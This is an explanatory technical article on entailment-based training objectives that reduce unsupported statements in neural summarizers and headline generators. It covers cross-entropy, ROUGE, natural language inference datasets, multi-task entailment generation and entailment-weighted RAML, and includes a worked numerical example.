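# Entailment losses for training text generators to stay faithful to their source

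## Why text generators add unsupported statements, and what entailment offers

An entailment loss is a training objective that pushes a text generator towards statements its source text supports. Researchers have used such losses since 2017, mostly for summarization, where a neural network reads an article or a sentence and writes a shorter version. These networks write fluently but often include names, dates or events that have no basis in the source. Other tasks have the same problem. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from translation, in which Michael goes to the bookstore on Thursday in the Chinese original, but goes happily and takes a friend in the English version.

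One text entails another when a reader of the first would conclude that the second is true. Computational linguists have collected large sets of text pairs labeled for entailment and trained classifiers to recognize it. An entailment loss uses these pairs or classifiers as a second training signal, in addition to the human-written examples that a generator normally imitates.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2018) give an example of this kind of error in *Ensure the Correctness of the Summary*. In their source sentence, France wins the gold medal in the women's team epee event at the fencing world championships by beating China. The human-written reference headline is "france beats china for women 's epee team gold". A standard model produced "canada wins women 's epee team event", which is fluent and on topic but names the wrong winner. Li, Zhu and colleagues suspect that the model represents country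 names by very similar vectors.

### What cross-entropy training rewards

The model in that example is a sequence-to-sequence model, which has two parts. An encoder turns the source into vectors of numbers. A decoder then writes the output one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the source and the tokens so far. For a source $x$ and a reference $y^*$ of $T$ tokens, the cross-entropy loss is

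$$L_{\text{CE}}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y^* \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y^*_t \mid y^*_{<t}, x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the network and $y^*_{<t}$ for the reference tokens before position $t$. The training algorithm adjusts $\theta$ to make this number smaller, averaged over many pairs, and so raises the probability of each reference token. The source enters the formula only as something to condition on. No term compares the content of an output with the content of the source.

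Suppose the decoder gives "france" a probability of 0.6 as the first word of the headline. The loss at that position is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, whether the remaining 0.4 lies on "canada" or on "french", which could start a correct headline. Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, make the general point that this objective treats all outputs other than the reference as equally wrong. They also note that people like it because it takes little compute, since the model doesn't have to generate any output. But this also means that a headline like the Canadian one is never generated and corrected during training.

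The usual test score has a similar gap: it penalizes a word that makes the output wrong no more than any other mismatch. Chin-Yew Lin's *ROUGE* (2004) counts the words and word sequences that an output shares with a human-written summary. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words; researchers usually report a balance of precision and recall. Although one word makes it wrong, the Canadian headline shares four of its seven words with the nine-word reference (counting "'s" as a word), and scores 0.50 on ROUGE-1 and 0.43 on ROUGE-2. An invented but correct headline, "french women defeat china to take gold", shares three words and no pairs, and scores 0.38 and 0.

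Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, compared automatic scores with human judgments of whether summaries were faithful, meaning that they contained only what the source supports. The rank correlation with human judgments was 0.197 for ROUGE-1, 0.162 for ROUGE-2 and 0.431 for an entailment classifier's score. The classifier's correlation was only moderate, but more than twice as high as either ROUGE score's.

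### References that go beyond their source

In the fencing example, the model made an error even though the reference was faithful to the source. Often, though, the reference contains facts that are not in the source, and cross-entropy training then trains the model to add unsupported facts.

The best-known case is XSum, a dataset that Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, built from BBC articles to provide one-sentence summaries that a model could not produce by copying. According to Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, each summary is the article's opening sentence and the source is everything after it. A journalist has no reason to repeat a fact from the first sentence later in the article, so the summary can contain facts that are missing from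 the source.

Maynez and colleagues measured how often this happens. Trained annotators read 500 test-set articles, each with its reference summary and the summaries from four models, and marked every passage that the article did not support. They separated *intrinsic* errors, which misrepresent material from the source, from *extrinsic* errors, which add material from elsewhere. A summary counted as unfaithful only if all three of its annotators had marked the same word, so the figures are more likely to be too low than too high.

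| Writer of the summary | Intrinsic error (%) | Extrinsic error (%) | Either (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC journalists (the references) | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 |
| Recurrent network that can copy words | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 |
| Convolutional network | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 |
| Transformer without pretraining | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 |
| Transformer pretrained as BERT | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 |

Only 23.1% of the references were faithful. Roit and colleagues later had their own raters judge 100 XSum references and found that 23.6% were faithful.

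The models add material about as often as the journalists do, as we would expect if they had learned to imitate them. But the models' additions come from patterns learned in training rather than from a journalist's knowledge. For example, one article covers Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. The reference gives the year, 2016, which the article never mentions. One model also added the correct year, but another called the candidate Nigel Goldsmith. Imitation does not explain the intrinsic errors, however. These appear more than twice as often in the models' output as in the references, so better data alone would probably leave much of the problem unsolved.

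Matching rates on a single dataset do not show that the data cause the unsupported statements, but *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) compares two datasets. Models trained on CNN/DailyMail, where references stay close to the wording of the article, were significantly more faithful than models trained on XSum. The type of error also differed, with conflicts with the source more common after training on CNN/DailyMail and additions more common after training on XSum. The two datasets differ in more than the faithfulness of their references, but this pattern is what one would expect if models learn to add unsupported statements from references that contain them.

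Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, explain how the loss produces this effect. They sorted 300 headlines from Gigaword, a large collection of news text with headlines, and found that 35% required facts absent from the text. For example, one headline about a Microsoft software upgrade includes the release day, "Thursday", which the text does not give. Cross-entropy grows without limit as the probability of a reference token approaches zero, so the model has to give "Thursday" a reasonable probability, and it will then add days of the week to other headlines too. The average loss was 34.3 on the headlines that needed new facts and 20.5 on the rest, so about a third of the data produces nearly half of the total loss and has a disproportionate influence on training. Kang and Hashimoto's remedy is to drop the examples with the highest loss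 during training, which does not involve entailment.

### Unfaithful is not the same as false

The year 2016 in the Goldsmith summary is true but unfaithful to the source. A faithful summary can also contain errors, because it repeats any mistakes in the article it summarizes.

Maynez and colleagues checked how often additions are true. They gave annotators the 1,869 model outputs that contained an error of either type, along with access to Wikipedia and Google. For the pretrained Transformer, 7.8% of all outputs were unfaithful but true, about a tenth of its unfaithful outputs. *Hallucinated but Factual!* (2021) examines single entities (people, places, dates) and classifies factual additions separately from false ones. According to Li, Wu and colleagues, later work of this kind found that more than half of the added entities were factual. The two results conflict less than they seem to,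 because Maynez and colleagues counted a summary as true only if everything in it checked out and all three annotators agreed. A summary with one wrong name therefore didn't count as true, even if its other additions were correct.

Maynez and colleagues think a summarizer should be allowed such additions if they are true and improve the summary. They point out that a good sports report draws on knowledge of the game. An entailment loss discourages even true additions, because its classifier receives only the source and the output and so cannot distinguish a true outside fact from a plausible invention. Some background knowledge is still permitted, since entailment allows a reader to use ordinary knowledge of the world, but the line between ordinary knowledge and an outside fact is not sharp.

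### The entailment relation and its three labels

Under the working definition in *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues, 2007), a text entails a hypothesis if a person with a common understanding of language and common background knowledge can infer from the text that the hypothesis is most likely true. A very probable inference counts, even if it cannot be proved logically. If any part of the hypothesis does not follow, the text does not entail it.

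One example comes from work on summarization. In the text, two American commissions are preparing reports for President Bush, and Iran has invited the presidents of Iraq and Syria to Tehran. In the hypothesis, Bush meets those presidents in Tehran. Every name in the hypothesis appears in the text, but the claim does not follow. If the source is treated as the text and the summary as the hypothesis, entailment comes very close to the definition of a faithful summary. It does not measure whether the summary is good. Entailment runs only from source to summary, so a summary that leaves out the main point passes as easily as one that contains it.

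The challenge of 2007 used 1,600 pairs and mostly asked for yes or no. Neural networks need far more data, and the datasets that supply it use three labels. For the Stanford corpus, SNLI, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, showed crowdworkers the caption of a photo without the photo. The workers wrote one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions suggested these:

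- *Entailment:* "There are animals outdoors."
- *Neutral:* "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- *Contradiction:* "The pets are sitting on a couch."

SNLI has 570,152 pairs, but its premises are short captions that average 14 tokens. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) repeated the procedure for ten genres of written and spoken English, including travel guides and telephone calls. The resulting dataset, MultiNLI, has 433,000 pairs, but its premises still average only 22 words. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built the ANLI dataset, using passages of several sentences as premises and asking workers to write hypotheses that a strong classifier would get wrong. They collected 162,865 training examples over three rounds, with a stronger classifier each time. These passages are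 closer than captions to what a summarizer reads, but full news articles are longer still, which is one of several reasons why classifiers trained on these datasets make mistakes on summaries.

The label "neutral" can mislead, because in everyday use the word suggests something harmless. The headline "france wins epee gold in paris" would be neutral with respect to the fencing source, which names no city, but readers will take the city to be part of the report. Under the rule of Giampiccolo and colleagues, the source does not entail this headline, just as it does not entail the one about Canada. In the XSum outputs above, extrinsic errors outnumber intrinsic ones by more than three to one, so a loss that penalized only contradictions would miss most of the errors.

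The distinction between neutral and contradiction is also unstable. Bowman and colleagues discuss two sentences that report a boat sinking, one in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same event and are neutral if they do not. Similarly, "canada wins women 's epee team event" contradicts the source only if we assume that both concern the same championship. Readers always assume that a summary describes the same event as its source, but a classifier may not. When Maynez and colleagues ran a classifier trained on MultiNLI over the XSum references, it labelled 32.8% as entailed, 47.2% as neutral and 20.0% as contradicted, although their annotators had found intrinsic errors in just 7.4%. Maynez and colleagues would rule out only contradictions, in keeping with their tolerance for true additions. For a loss meant to enforce faithfulness,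 it is safer to use the probability of entailment alone and treat both neutral and contradiction as errors.

### Adding entailment to the loss

In its general form, the training objective becomes

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \, L_{\text{ent}}$$

where $L_{\text{ent}}$ is the entailment term and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. At $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary training. The entailment term cannot do the job alone, because it is too easy to satisfy: as Maynez and colleagues observe, an article always entails its own first sentence. Cross-entropy keeps the output fluent and relevant. On a dataset like XSum the two terms also pull against each other, since one of them raises the probability of references that the other would mark down. Any gain in faithfulness there is likely to cost some ROUGE, and a lower ROUGE need not mean a worse summary.

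The formula doesn't specify where the entailment term gets its value. A classifier scores a finished text, which the decoder produces by picking words. A tiny change to a parameter either leaves "canada" in place or replaces it, so the classifier's score has no slope for the usual training algorithm to follow. Researchers have addressed or avoided this problem in five places.

Entailment can enter training through shared parameters. The headline generator's encoder or decoder is also trained on entailment pairs, and $L_{\text{ent}}$ is the loss on that second task, so no classifier scores the headlines. The hope is that a network that has learned to distinguish "france won" from "canada won" on one task will also do so on the other. Entailment can also change the target distribution used in cross-entropy, moving some weight from the reference to similar outputs, with more going to those that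 the source entails. Li, Zhu and colleagues tried both methods.

A reward, by contrast, applies to the model's own writing. The model samples a headline, a classifier scores it, and a policy gradient method makes high-scoring headlines more probable. Training can now correct "canada wins" because the model's own headlines are scored. The sum above only roughly describes this kind of training. Roit and colleagues, for instance, train with cross-entropy first, then combine the entailment reward with a penalty for drifting away from that first model. Training can also use pairs of outputs. The classifier then only has to rank the French headline above the Canadian one, and training widens the gap in probability between them. Finally, the signal can apply to parts of an output. Six of the seven words in the Canadian headline are fine, and a single score for the whole headline doesn't show which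 word is wrong.

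## Training one model both to summarize and to write entailed sentences

The first approach was to share a model's parameters between two writing tasks. In 2017 Ramakanth Pasunuru, Mohit Bansal and colleagues at the University of North Carolina began to train text generators on a second task, *entailment generation*, in which a model reads a premise and writes a sentence that follows from it. They hoped that a network trained this way would also write summaries that follow from their source.

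### Learning to write what follows

The examples come from the photo captions of SNLI, where 190,113 pairs are labeled "entailment". Pasunuru and Bansal (2017), in *Multi-Task Video Captioning with Video and Entailment Generation*, kept these and dropped the neutral and contradictory pairs. The remaining pairs resemble a summarization dataset, with the premise as the source and the entailed caption as the reference, so a sequence-to-sequence model can learn the task with ordinary cross-entropy.

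Given a premise about a man on stilts who plays a tuba for money on a boardwalk, the trained model wrote "a man is playing an instrument". Given one about a child in a Spiderman costume ringing a doorbell, it wrote "a child is dressed as a superhero". In both cases it left out details and replaced a specific word with a more general one without adding anything, which summarizers also need to do.

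Pasunuru and Bansal designed the task for video captioning, reasoning that a video entails its caption. Their captioner shared its decoder with an entailment generator. This raised METEOR, a word-matching score that accepts synonyms, from 35.0 to 35.9 on a set of YouTube clips. They also report, without figures, that entailment generation helped significantly more than adding a language model (a network trained only to continue English text). SNLI suited this task well because its photo captions are much like video captions, but it is much less like news.

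### One decoder for headlines and captions

Pasunuru, Guo and Bansal (2017) applied the idea to headlines in *Towards Improving Abstractive Summarization via Entailment Generation*. Their summarizer and entailment generator are both recurrent networks, which process and produce text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. Both use attention, which lets the decoder draw on the most relevant source words at each step. The two tasks have separate encoders but share a decoder and word vectors.

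Training alternates between 100 batches from Gigaword and 5 batches of caption pairs, starting with Gigaword. In the Gigaword batches, the source is the first sentence of a news article and the reference is its headline. These batches update the news encoder and the decoder, while the caption batches update the premise encoder and the same decoder. The ratio of 100 to 5 sets the relative weight of the two tasks, as $\lambda$ does in the general formula. If all batches are the same size, one pass through the 3.8 million headlines includes about 190,000 caption pairs, or about 1.3 passes through the 145,822 in the training set. The premise encoder is not used after training.

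On Gigaword, ROUGE-1 rose from 31.75 to 32.75 (on a scale of 0 to 100) and ROUGE-2 from 14.71 to 15.35. An earlier system had reached 33.78 on ROUGE-1, so the baseline left room for improvement. Without further training, the same models gained 0.43 points of ROUGE-1 on 500 news documents from a 2004 summarization contest.

Pasunuru and colleagues offer only examples as evidence of improved faithfulness. One source reports results from the second round of the French soccer league. The baseline wrote "first round results of french league soccer league", while the model with entailment training wrote "second round of french soccer league results". In another, Austrian women complain to Hillary Clinton about male domination. The baseline wrote "first lady meets with first lady", while the entailment-trained model wrote "austrian women complained about male domination". The entailment-trained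 model corrects the baseline's errors in both examples, but they didn't count how often this happens or how often the second task introduced a new error. The ROUGE gain can't replace those counts, because ROUGE tracks human judgments of faithfulness only weakly.

### What news summaries can gain from captions

Training computes both losses on text that people wrote, so it never corrects the model's own headlines, just as with cross-entropy alone. Adding the second task doesn't change the summarization loss for a given headline and set of parameters. It changes the decoder only by also training it on captions. Any gain in faithfulness must therefore transfer from writing about photos to writing about news.

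Learning to write entailed sentences may do little to improve news summaries. Photo captions seldom name a person, a city or a date, details that news summarizers often get wrong. The model is also trained only on correct hypotheses, so it gets no examples of what does not follow. (Training an encoder to recognize entailment, as Li, Zhu and colleagues did, uses the wrong hypotheses too.) In the design with a shared decoder, the encoder for news articles is not trained on the entailment task.

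A decoder could more easily learn to leave things out. When Pasunuru and Bansal looked at videos where their baseline had done better, the multi-task caption was often also correct, but a little less specific. A summarizer that learned to omit details in this way would make fewer errors because it would say less. Its summaries would be more faithful, but readers may not want such summaries.

ROUGE improved even though captions differ from news, so Pasunuru and colleagues suggest that the model is learning inference skills that do not depend on the domain. But the same result would appear if training on any second task helped, because the difference between the domains would not matter much then either.

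### Sharing only the upper layers

A year later, the same group extended this approach in *Soft Layer-Specific Multi-Task Summarization with Entailment and Question Generation* (Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal, 2018). They started from a stronger summarizer, a pointer-generator, which can copy words from the source as well as choose them from its vocabulary. They also added a third task, question generation, in which the model reads a sentence and writes a question that the sentence answers. This task is meant to teach the model which facts are important.

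Guo and colleagues used an encoder and a decoder with two layers each. Research on translation networks had found that layers next to the words mostly represent word structure, while layers further away represent meaning. The two tasks therefore shared only the encoder layer furthest from the input, the decoder layer furthest from the output, and the attention parameters between them. Each task kept its own layers next to the words, where captions and news differ most.

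They also changed what sharing means. In *hard sharing*, which is the usual method, two tasks use one set of parameters and both adjust it directly. In *soft sharing*, each task has its own copy, and a penalty keeps the copies close together. The summarizer's loss becomes

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{CE}}(\theta) + \mu \, L_{\text{cov}}(\theta) + \gamma \, \lVert \theta_s - \psi_s \rVert$$

Here $\theta_s$ is the summarizer's copy of the shared layers, $\psi_s$ is the other task's copy, and the last term is the distance between them. $L_{\text{cov}}$ discourages repetition and is unrelated to entailment. At $\gamma = 0$ the models are independent, and a very large $\gamma$ would come close to hard sharing. For CNN/DailyMail with entailment generation, Guo and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.00005. The captions affect the summarizer only through the distance term, which pulls $\theta_s$ towards parameters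 that work well for writing captions.

Each model is first trained about 90% of the way on its own task. Guo and colleagues found that a fully trained summarizer got stuck, while an untrained entailment generator could pull the summarizer's parameters towards random values. Training then alternates three batches of CNN/DailyMail with two of SNLI, or twenty of Gigaword with one of SNLI.

| Training tasks | CNN/DailyMail ROUGE-1 | CNN/DailyMail ROUGE-2 | Gigaword ROUGE-1 | Gigaword ROUGE-2 |
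|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization only | 39.56 | 17.52 | 34.26 | 16.40 |
| With entailment generation | 39.84 | 17.63 | 35.45 | 17.16 |
| With question generation | 39.73 | 17.59 | 35.48 | 17.31 |
| With both | 39.81 | 17.64 | 35.98 | 17.76 |

Adding entailment generation raises ROUGE-1 by 0.28 points on CNN/DailyMail and 1.19 on Gigaword. Both gains are statistically significant in a test that resamples the test articles, but this test does not measure variation between training runs.

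The gain on CNN/DailyMail also depends heavily on the design. Guo and colleagues compared their three-task model, which scored 39.81, with four alternatives. Hard sharing of the same layers scored 39.51. Soft sharing of the two decoder layers alone, which is closest to the 2017 design, scored 39.62. Sharing the layers next to the words scored 39.51, and also sharing the attention parameters lowered the score to 39.32. Three of the four are below the 39.56 that the summarizer reached with no second task, so caption data evidently don't improve a news summarizer under every arrangement. The choice of design is more credible because Guo and colleagues made it on separate validation data, not on the test set, and because the upper layers worked best, as their account of meaning would predict.

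### Did the summaries become more faithful?

Guo and colleagues measured entailment, which the 2017 paper did not. They ran an entailment classifier on each summary sentence, with the article as the premise. The average probability of entailment was 0.907 for the baseline and 0.912 for the model with entailment generation. The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001) but small, and it reduces the average probability of non-entailment by about 5%.

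The baseline's summaries needed little correction, because these models mostly copy, and a summary made of the source's own phrases will usually follow from it. In the three-task model's summaries, only 2.84% of pairs of neighbouring words were absent from the article. The classifier may also slightly favour the new model for its style, because it probably learned what an entailed sentence looks like from SNLI, which uses the same captions the generator learned from.

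For the second measurement, a program that recognizes dates and the names of people, places and organizations searched the summaries for any that did not appear in the article. The model with entailment generation produced 17.2% fewer of these than the baseline. In one example, the baseline wrote that a footballer was "cleared to play in the scottish cup final on may 30", and the other model wrote much the same sentence without the date.

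This is the best evidence in either paper that the second task reduces a recognizable type of error. But Guo and colleagues give only the relative change, so a reader can't tell whether such names were originally common or rare. The count also doesn't adjust for length, and a model that writes fewer names will usually write fewer wrong ones. And it misses summaries that put the right names in the wrong relation, such as swapping a winner and a loser.

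Guo and colleagues illustrate the improvement with a puzzling example. The article reports that Celtic have complained about a refereeing decision, but the summaries from the baseline and an earlier pointer-generator are about John Hartson, a former player the article does not mention. Guo and colleagues treat Hartson as an unsupported addition. However, both summaries also describe how Celtic lost a lead and then the match, in identical wording that does not appear in the article. Two separately trained models are unlikely to have invented the same long phrase. More likely, they were summarizing a different article about the same controversy or repeating one from their training data. If so, the example provides little evidence about entailment.

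Guo and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. The crowdworkers saw each article with its reference and two summaries, and chose the better summary or called it a tie. On "relevance", the multi-task model won 43 times and the baseline 22 times, with 35 ties. If each article counts as one vote, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. On Gigaword the result was 33 to 22, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance almost one time in five.

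These votes don't isolate faithfulness. The instructions for relevance asked for important information, correctness and no redundancy, so a worker could prefer a summary for covering the main point even if it contained an invented date. The model in the comparison had also been trained on question generation, which is meant to improve the choice of important facts. The votes could therefore come entirely from better selection, and no human comparison covers a model trained only on summarization and entailment generation.

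In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) later had three people with experience in summarization research score the summaries of 16 systems on 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. The raters scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four scales, including consistency, defined as containing only statements that the source entails. The three-task model of Guo and colleagues scored 4.90 on consistency, the earlier pointer-generator 4.65, and the human-written references 4.47.

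More copying does not seem to explain the difference. Fabbri and colleagues also measured the length of copied passages, and the three-task model's were shorter than the pointer-generator's (an average of 22 words against 26, taken over all the words in the summaries). But this pointer-generator is the older one-layer model, not the two-layer baseline that Guo and colleagues built, so some of the gain may come from the change of architecture. Some may also come from question generation.

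### Would any second task have helped?

A second task can improve a network without teaching it anything relevant. A network trained on one dataset for long enough begins to fit that dataset's random quirks, and adding a second task can prevent this. This effect is called regularization. Guo and colleagues used no dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and no other regularization except a limit on the size of the updates, so their baseline had room to benefit. Their soft-sharing penalty also has the form of a standard regularizer. If $\psi_s$ were set to zero, the penalty would only keep the parameters small.

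Guo and colleagues tested whether the extra data alone could explain the gain. They trained word vectors on SNLI and on the question dataset and put them into the summarizer. They report that both two-task models did significantly better than this summarizer, but they give no scores. This control makes it unlikely that the gain came only from seeing more words in context. It doesn't test for regularization, because a summarizer with pretrained word vectors still trains on one task, so it never alternates between tasks and no second task affects its upper layers.

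On Gigaword, Guo and colleagues found that question generation raised ROUGE-1 by 1.22 points and entailment generation by 1.19, even though writing questions requires no entailed statements. The two tasks may help for different reasons, as they believe, and the further gain from using both fits that view. The entailment classifier could have helped to test this. If entailment generation teaches inference, the question-trained model's summaries should score lower than the entailment-trained model's 0.912, but they report the classifier's score only for the baseline and the entailment-trained model.

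A small amount of training on a second task can improve translation. Luong, Le and colleagues (2015) introduced the method of alternating batches in *Multi-task Sequence to Sequence Learning*. They mixed 5 batches of image captioning into every 100 of German-to-English translation, the ratio Pasunuru and colleagues later used. BLEU, the usual overlap score for translation, rose from 17.8 to 18.5. One batch of grammatical parsing per 100 raised the English-to-German score from 14.3 to 15.8.

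Replacing the second task with a meaningless one can show whether a gain comes from the task's content or from side effects of training on it. Pham, Macháček and Bojar (2019), in *Promoting the Knowledge of Source Syntax in Transformer NMT Is Not Needed*, ran this test for grammar. They trained part of a translation model to predict which word each source word depends on, and BLEU for Czech to English rose from 36.66 to 38.01. The gain was the same when they substituted a dummy structure in which every word depends on the one before it. Kocmi, Macháček and Bojar (2021), in *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation*, describe a similar experiment in which the model had to produce a grammatical tag for each word. Translation improved with both real and random tags.

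Not all of this evidence supports regularization as the explanation. Pham and colleagues also tried alternating examples, which is closer to how entailment generation works. In that setup, single grammatical tasks did better than the dummy tasks, so the content of the second task did matter. German-to-Czech translation scored 17.87 with one grammatical task, 17.51 with counting the source words and 16.07 with copying the source, all below the 19.74 of translation alone. A second task can thus contribute something through its content and still lower the score overall, which may be what happened with hard sharing on CNN/DailyMail.

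The North Carolina group does not report a control that replaces entailment generation with a dummy task, although SNLI makes one easy to build. Its neutral and contradictory pairs have the same premises as the entailed pairs, and are similar in style and length. A summarizer that shared layers with a generator of contradictions would be regularized just as much while being taught the opposite about inference. If it became as faithful as a summarizer trained alongside entailment generation, the gain would not depend on the entailment label.

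The closest substitute is a model from the same laboratory, described in *Closed-Book Training to Improve Summarization Encoder Memory* (Jiang and Bansal, 2018). It adds to a pointer-generator a second decoder that cannot attend to the source or copy from it. Both decoders were trained to write the same news summaries, and the second was added only to make the shared encoder retain more information. ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail rose from 39.22 to 40.05. In the ratings by Fabbri and colleagues, this model scored 4.95 for consistency, against 4.90 for the model with entailment and question generation. That gap is too small to rank them, since even a system that only copies the article's first three sentences, which should score 5, scored 4.98. Still, raters found Jiang and Bansal's summaries at least as faithful, although their model used no entailment data.

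## Entailment recognition in the encoder and entailment-weighted training targets

In 2018 Li, Zhu and colleagues trained a headline generator's encoder to recognize entailment as well as to read news. They trained its decoder on altered reference headlines, with an entailment classifier setting the weight of each. They started from the shared decoder of Pasunuru and colleagues, but thought entailment was better suited to classification than to generation. They also had people judge whether headlines were correct, comparing models that differed only in entailment training.

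### A classifier on top of the encoder

The encoder is a recurrent network that reads a sentence in both directions. Its last forward state and its last backward state, joined together, form one vector for the whole sentence. In an entailment batch, the encoder turns the premise into such a vector $u$ and the hypothesis into another, $v$. A small classifier then receives the features

$$f = [\,|u-v|\,;\; u * v\,;\; u\,;\; v\,]$$

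where $*$ multiplies the two vectors number by number and the semicolons join the four results into one long vector. Three further layers convert $f$ into probabilities for entailment, neutral and contradiction. The difference and the product show where the two sentences agree, but they stay the same if premise and hypothesis change places. Entailment has a direction, so the classifier needs $u$ and $v$ as well.

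This design could help with the Canadian headline. If the encoder gives almost the same vector to two sentences that differ only in the country, $|u-v|$ is close to zero and the classifier can't detect the contradiction. Its loss pushes the vectors apart. The decoder starts from the same whole-sentence vector when it generates a headline, so a sharper distinction between countries could reach the output. However, Li and colleagues report the classifier's accuracy on SNLI, and if they also trained it on SNLI, the encoder learned entailment from photo captions that seldom name a country.

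Training alternates 100 batches of headlines with 10 batches of entailment pairs. Li and colleagues tried between 5 and 100 entailment batches. Entailment accuracy improved with more of them and eventually exceeded that of a classifier trained on entailment alone, so with 10 batches the shared encoder was probably still less accurate than that classifier. Their plot shows accuracy on an axis from 50% to 65%, while guessing among three labels would give about 33%. The encoder used to generate the headlines had therefore only partly learned to recognize entailment.

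It is also uncertain whether a model that learns to recognize good output will write better output. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a small language model to check its own answers to reasoning problems also improved the answers, while training it to answer did not improve its checking. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), however, trained a small model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles (routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start), and the model accurately told correct routes from incorrect ones but could not produce a single correct route. The model in the 2026 paper also checked its own work on the task it was learning, which is much closer to that task than classifying captions is to writing headlines.

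### Spreading the training target over altered references

For the decoder, Li and colleagues used reward-augmented maximum likelihood, or RAML, a method that Norouzi and colleagues introduced in 2016. Cross-entropy training puts all its weight on the reference. RAML spreads the weight over many possible outputs according to a reward $r$, which scores an output $y$ for the source $x$ and the reference $y^*$:

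$$q(y \mid x, y^*) = \frac{\exp\{r(x,y,y^*)/\tau\}}{\sum_{y'} \exp\{r(x,y',y^*)/\tau\}}$$

$$L_{\text{RAML}}(\theta) = -\sum_{y} q(y \mid x, y^*)\,\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

A high temperature $\tau$ makes the weights nearly equal, and a low one concentrates them on the outputs with the highest reward. There are far too many possible sentences to sum over, so the training program samples a sentence from $q$ and applies ordinary cross-entropy to it, as if a person had written it.

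Norouzi and colleagues used the negative edit distance between an output and the reference as the reward. In speech recognition, the phoneme error rate fell from 22.2% to 19.9%, averaged over four training runs. Average BLEU for English-to-French translation rose from 36.50 to 36.91. The best temperatures were 0.9 for speech and 0.85 for translation. At 0.9, the method changed nearly every speech target, often in five to nine places out of twenty. Training on references altered this much can improve a model even when nothing external judges which changes are harmless.

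They also proved that reinforcement learning, when it maximizes expected reward plus a bonus for varied output, has the same ideal distribution $q$ as RAML. The two methods differ in how they measure the distance between $q$ and the model's distribution $p_\theta$. RAML minimizes $D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$, which is large when the model gives too little probability to a sentence that $q$ favours, whereas reinforcement learning minimizes $D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, q)$, which is large when the model gives too much probability to a sentence that $q$ disfavours.

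This difference matters for faithfulness because the model gives too much probability to a sentence that names an invented winner, and RAML lowers that probability only indirectly, by raising the probability of other sentences. But RAML needs less computation than reinforcement learning and is more stable. Its distribution $q$ never changes during training, so training can use altered references prepared in advance, while reinforcement learning has to sample from a model that keeps changing.

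### The entailment reward and a worked example

Li and colleagues replaced the edit-based reward with

$$s(x,y,y^*) = \min\{e(x,y),\; e(x,y^*)\}$$

where $e(x,y)$ is the score that a classifier trained on MultiNLI gives to the claim that $x$ entails $y$. An altered headline thus earns a high reward only if the source entails both it and the original reference.

Swapping words in the reference for other words produces the candidates. A candidate with $d$ swapped words is drawn with probability proportional to $\exp\{-d/\tau\}$, and the program then multiplies its weight by $\exp\{(s+d)/\tau\}$. In the product, $d$ cancels and only $\exp\{s/\tau\}$ remains. The number of swapped words therefore affects which candidates are drawn, but over many draws it does not affect how much they count relative to each other.

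Suppose that only three candidates exist for the fencing headline. The entailment scores below are invented, and $\tau$ is 0.85, as in the experiments.

| Candidate headline | Words swapped | $e(x,y)$ | Reward $s$ | Share by distance alone | Share by entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| france beats china for women 's epee team gold (the reference) | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 62% | 42% |
| france defeats china for women 's epee team gold | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 19% | 42% |
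| canada beats china for women 's epee team gold | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 19% | 16% |

For the first two candidates, $\exp(0.90/0.85)$ is 2.88, and for the third, $\exp(0.05/0.85)$ is 1.06. Dividing each by their sum, 6.83, gives the shares in the last column. Cross-entropy would have given the reference 100%. The entailment reward more than doubles the share of the correct paraphrase, as intended, but the false headline that Canada won keeps almost as much weight as it had under distance alone, so the program would train the model to write it in 16% of cases.

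The temperature causes this, because entailment scores only range from 0 to 1. At $\tau = 0.85$, a perfectly entailed sentence gets at most $\exp(1/0.85) \approx 3.2$ times the weight of one that scores zero. The same temperature worked well for Norouzi and colleagues' translation models, but their reward could fall by a full point with every changed word. At $\tau = 0.1$, the Canadian headline's share in the example would drop to about 0.01%.

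The formula also becomes unreliable with few draws. It multiplies a drawn candidate's weight by 3.2 for each swapped word, to make up for the candidate's smaller chance of appearing. Raising the entailment score from its minimum to its maximum has an equally large effect. If the program drew the reference and the Canadian headline once each, the Canadian headline would receive 54% of the weight. Li and colleagues do not report how many candidates they drew for each reference.

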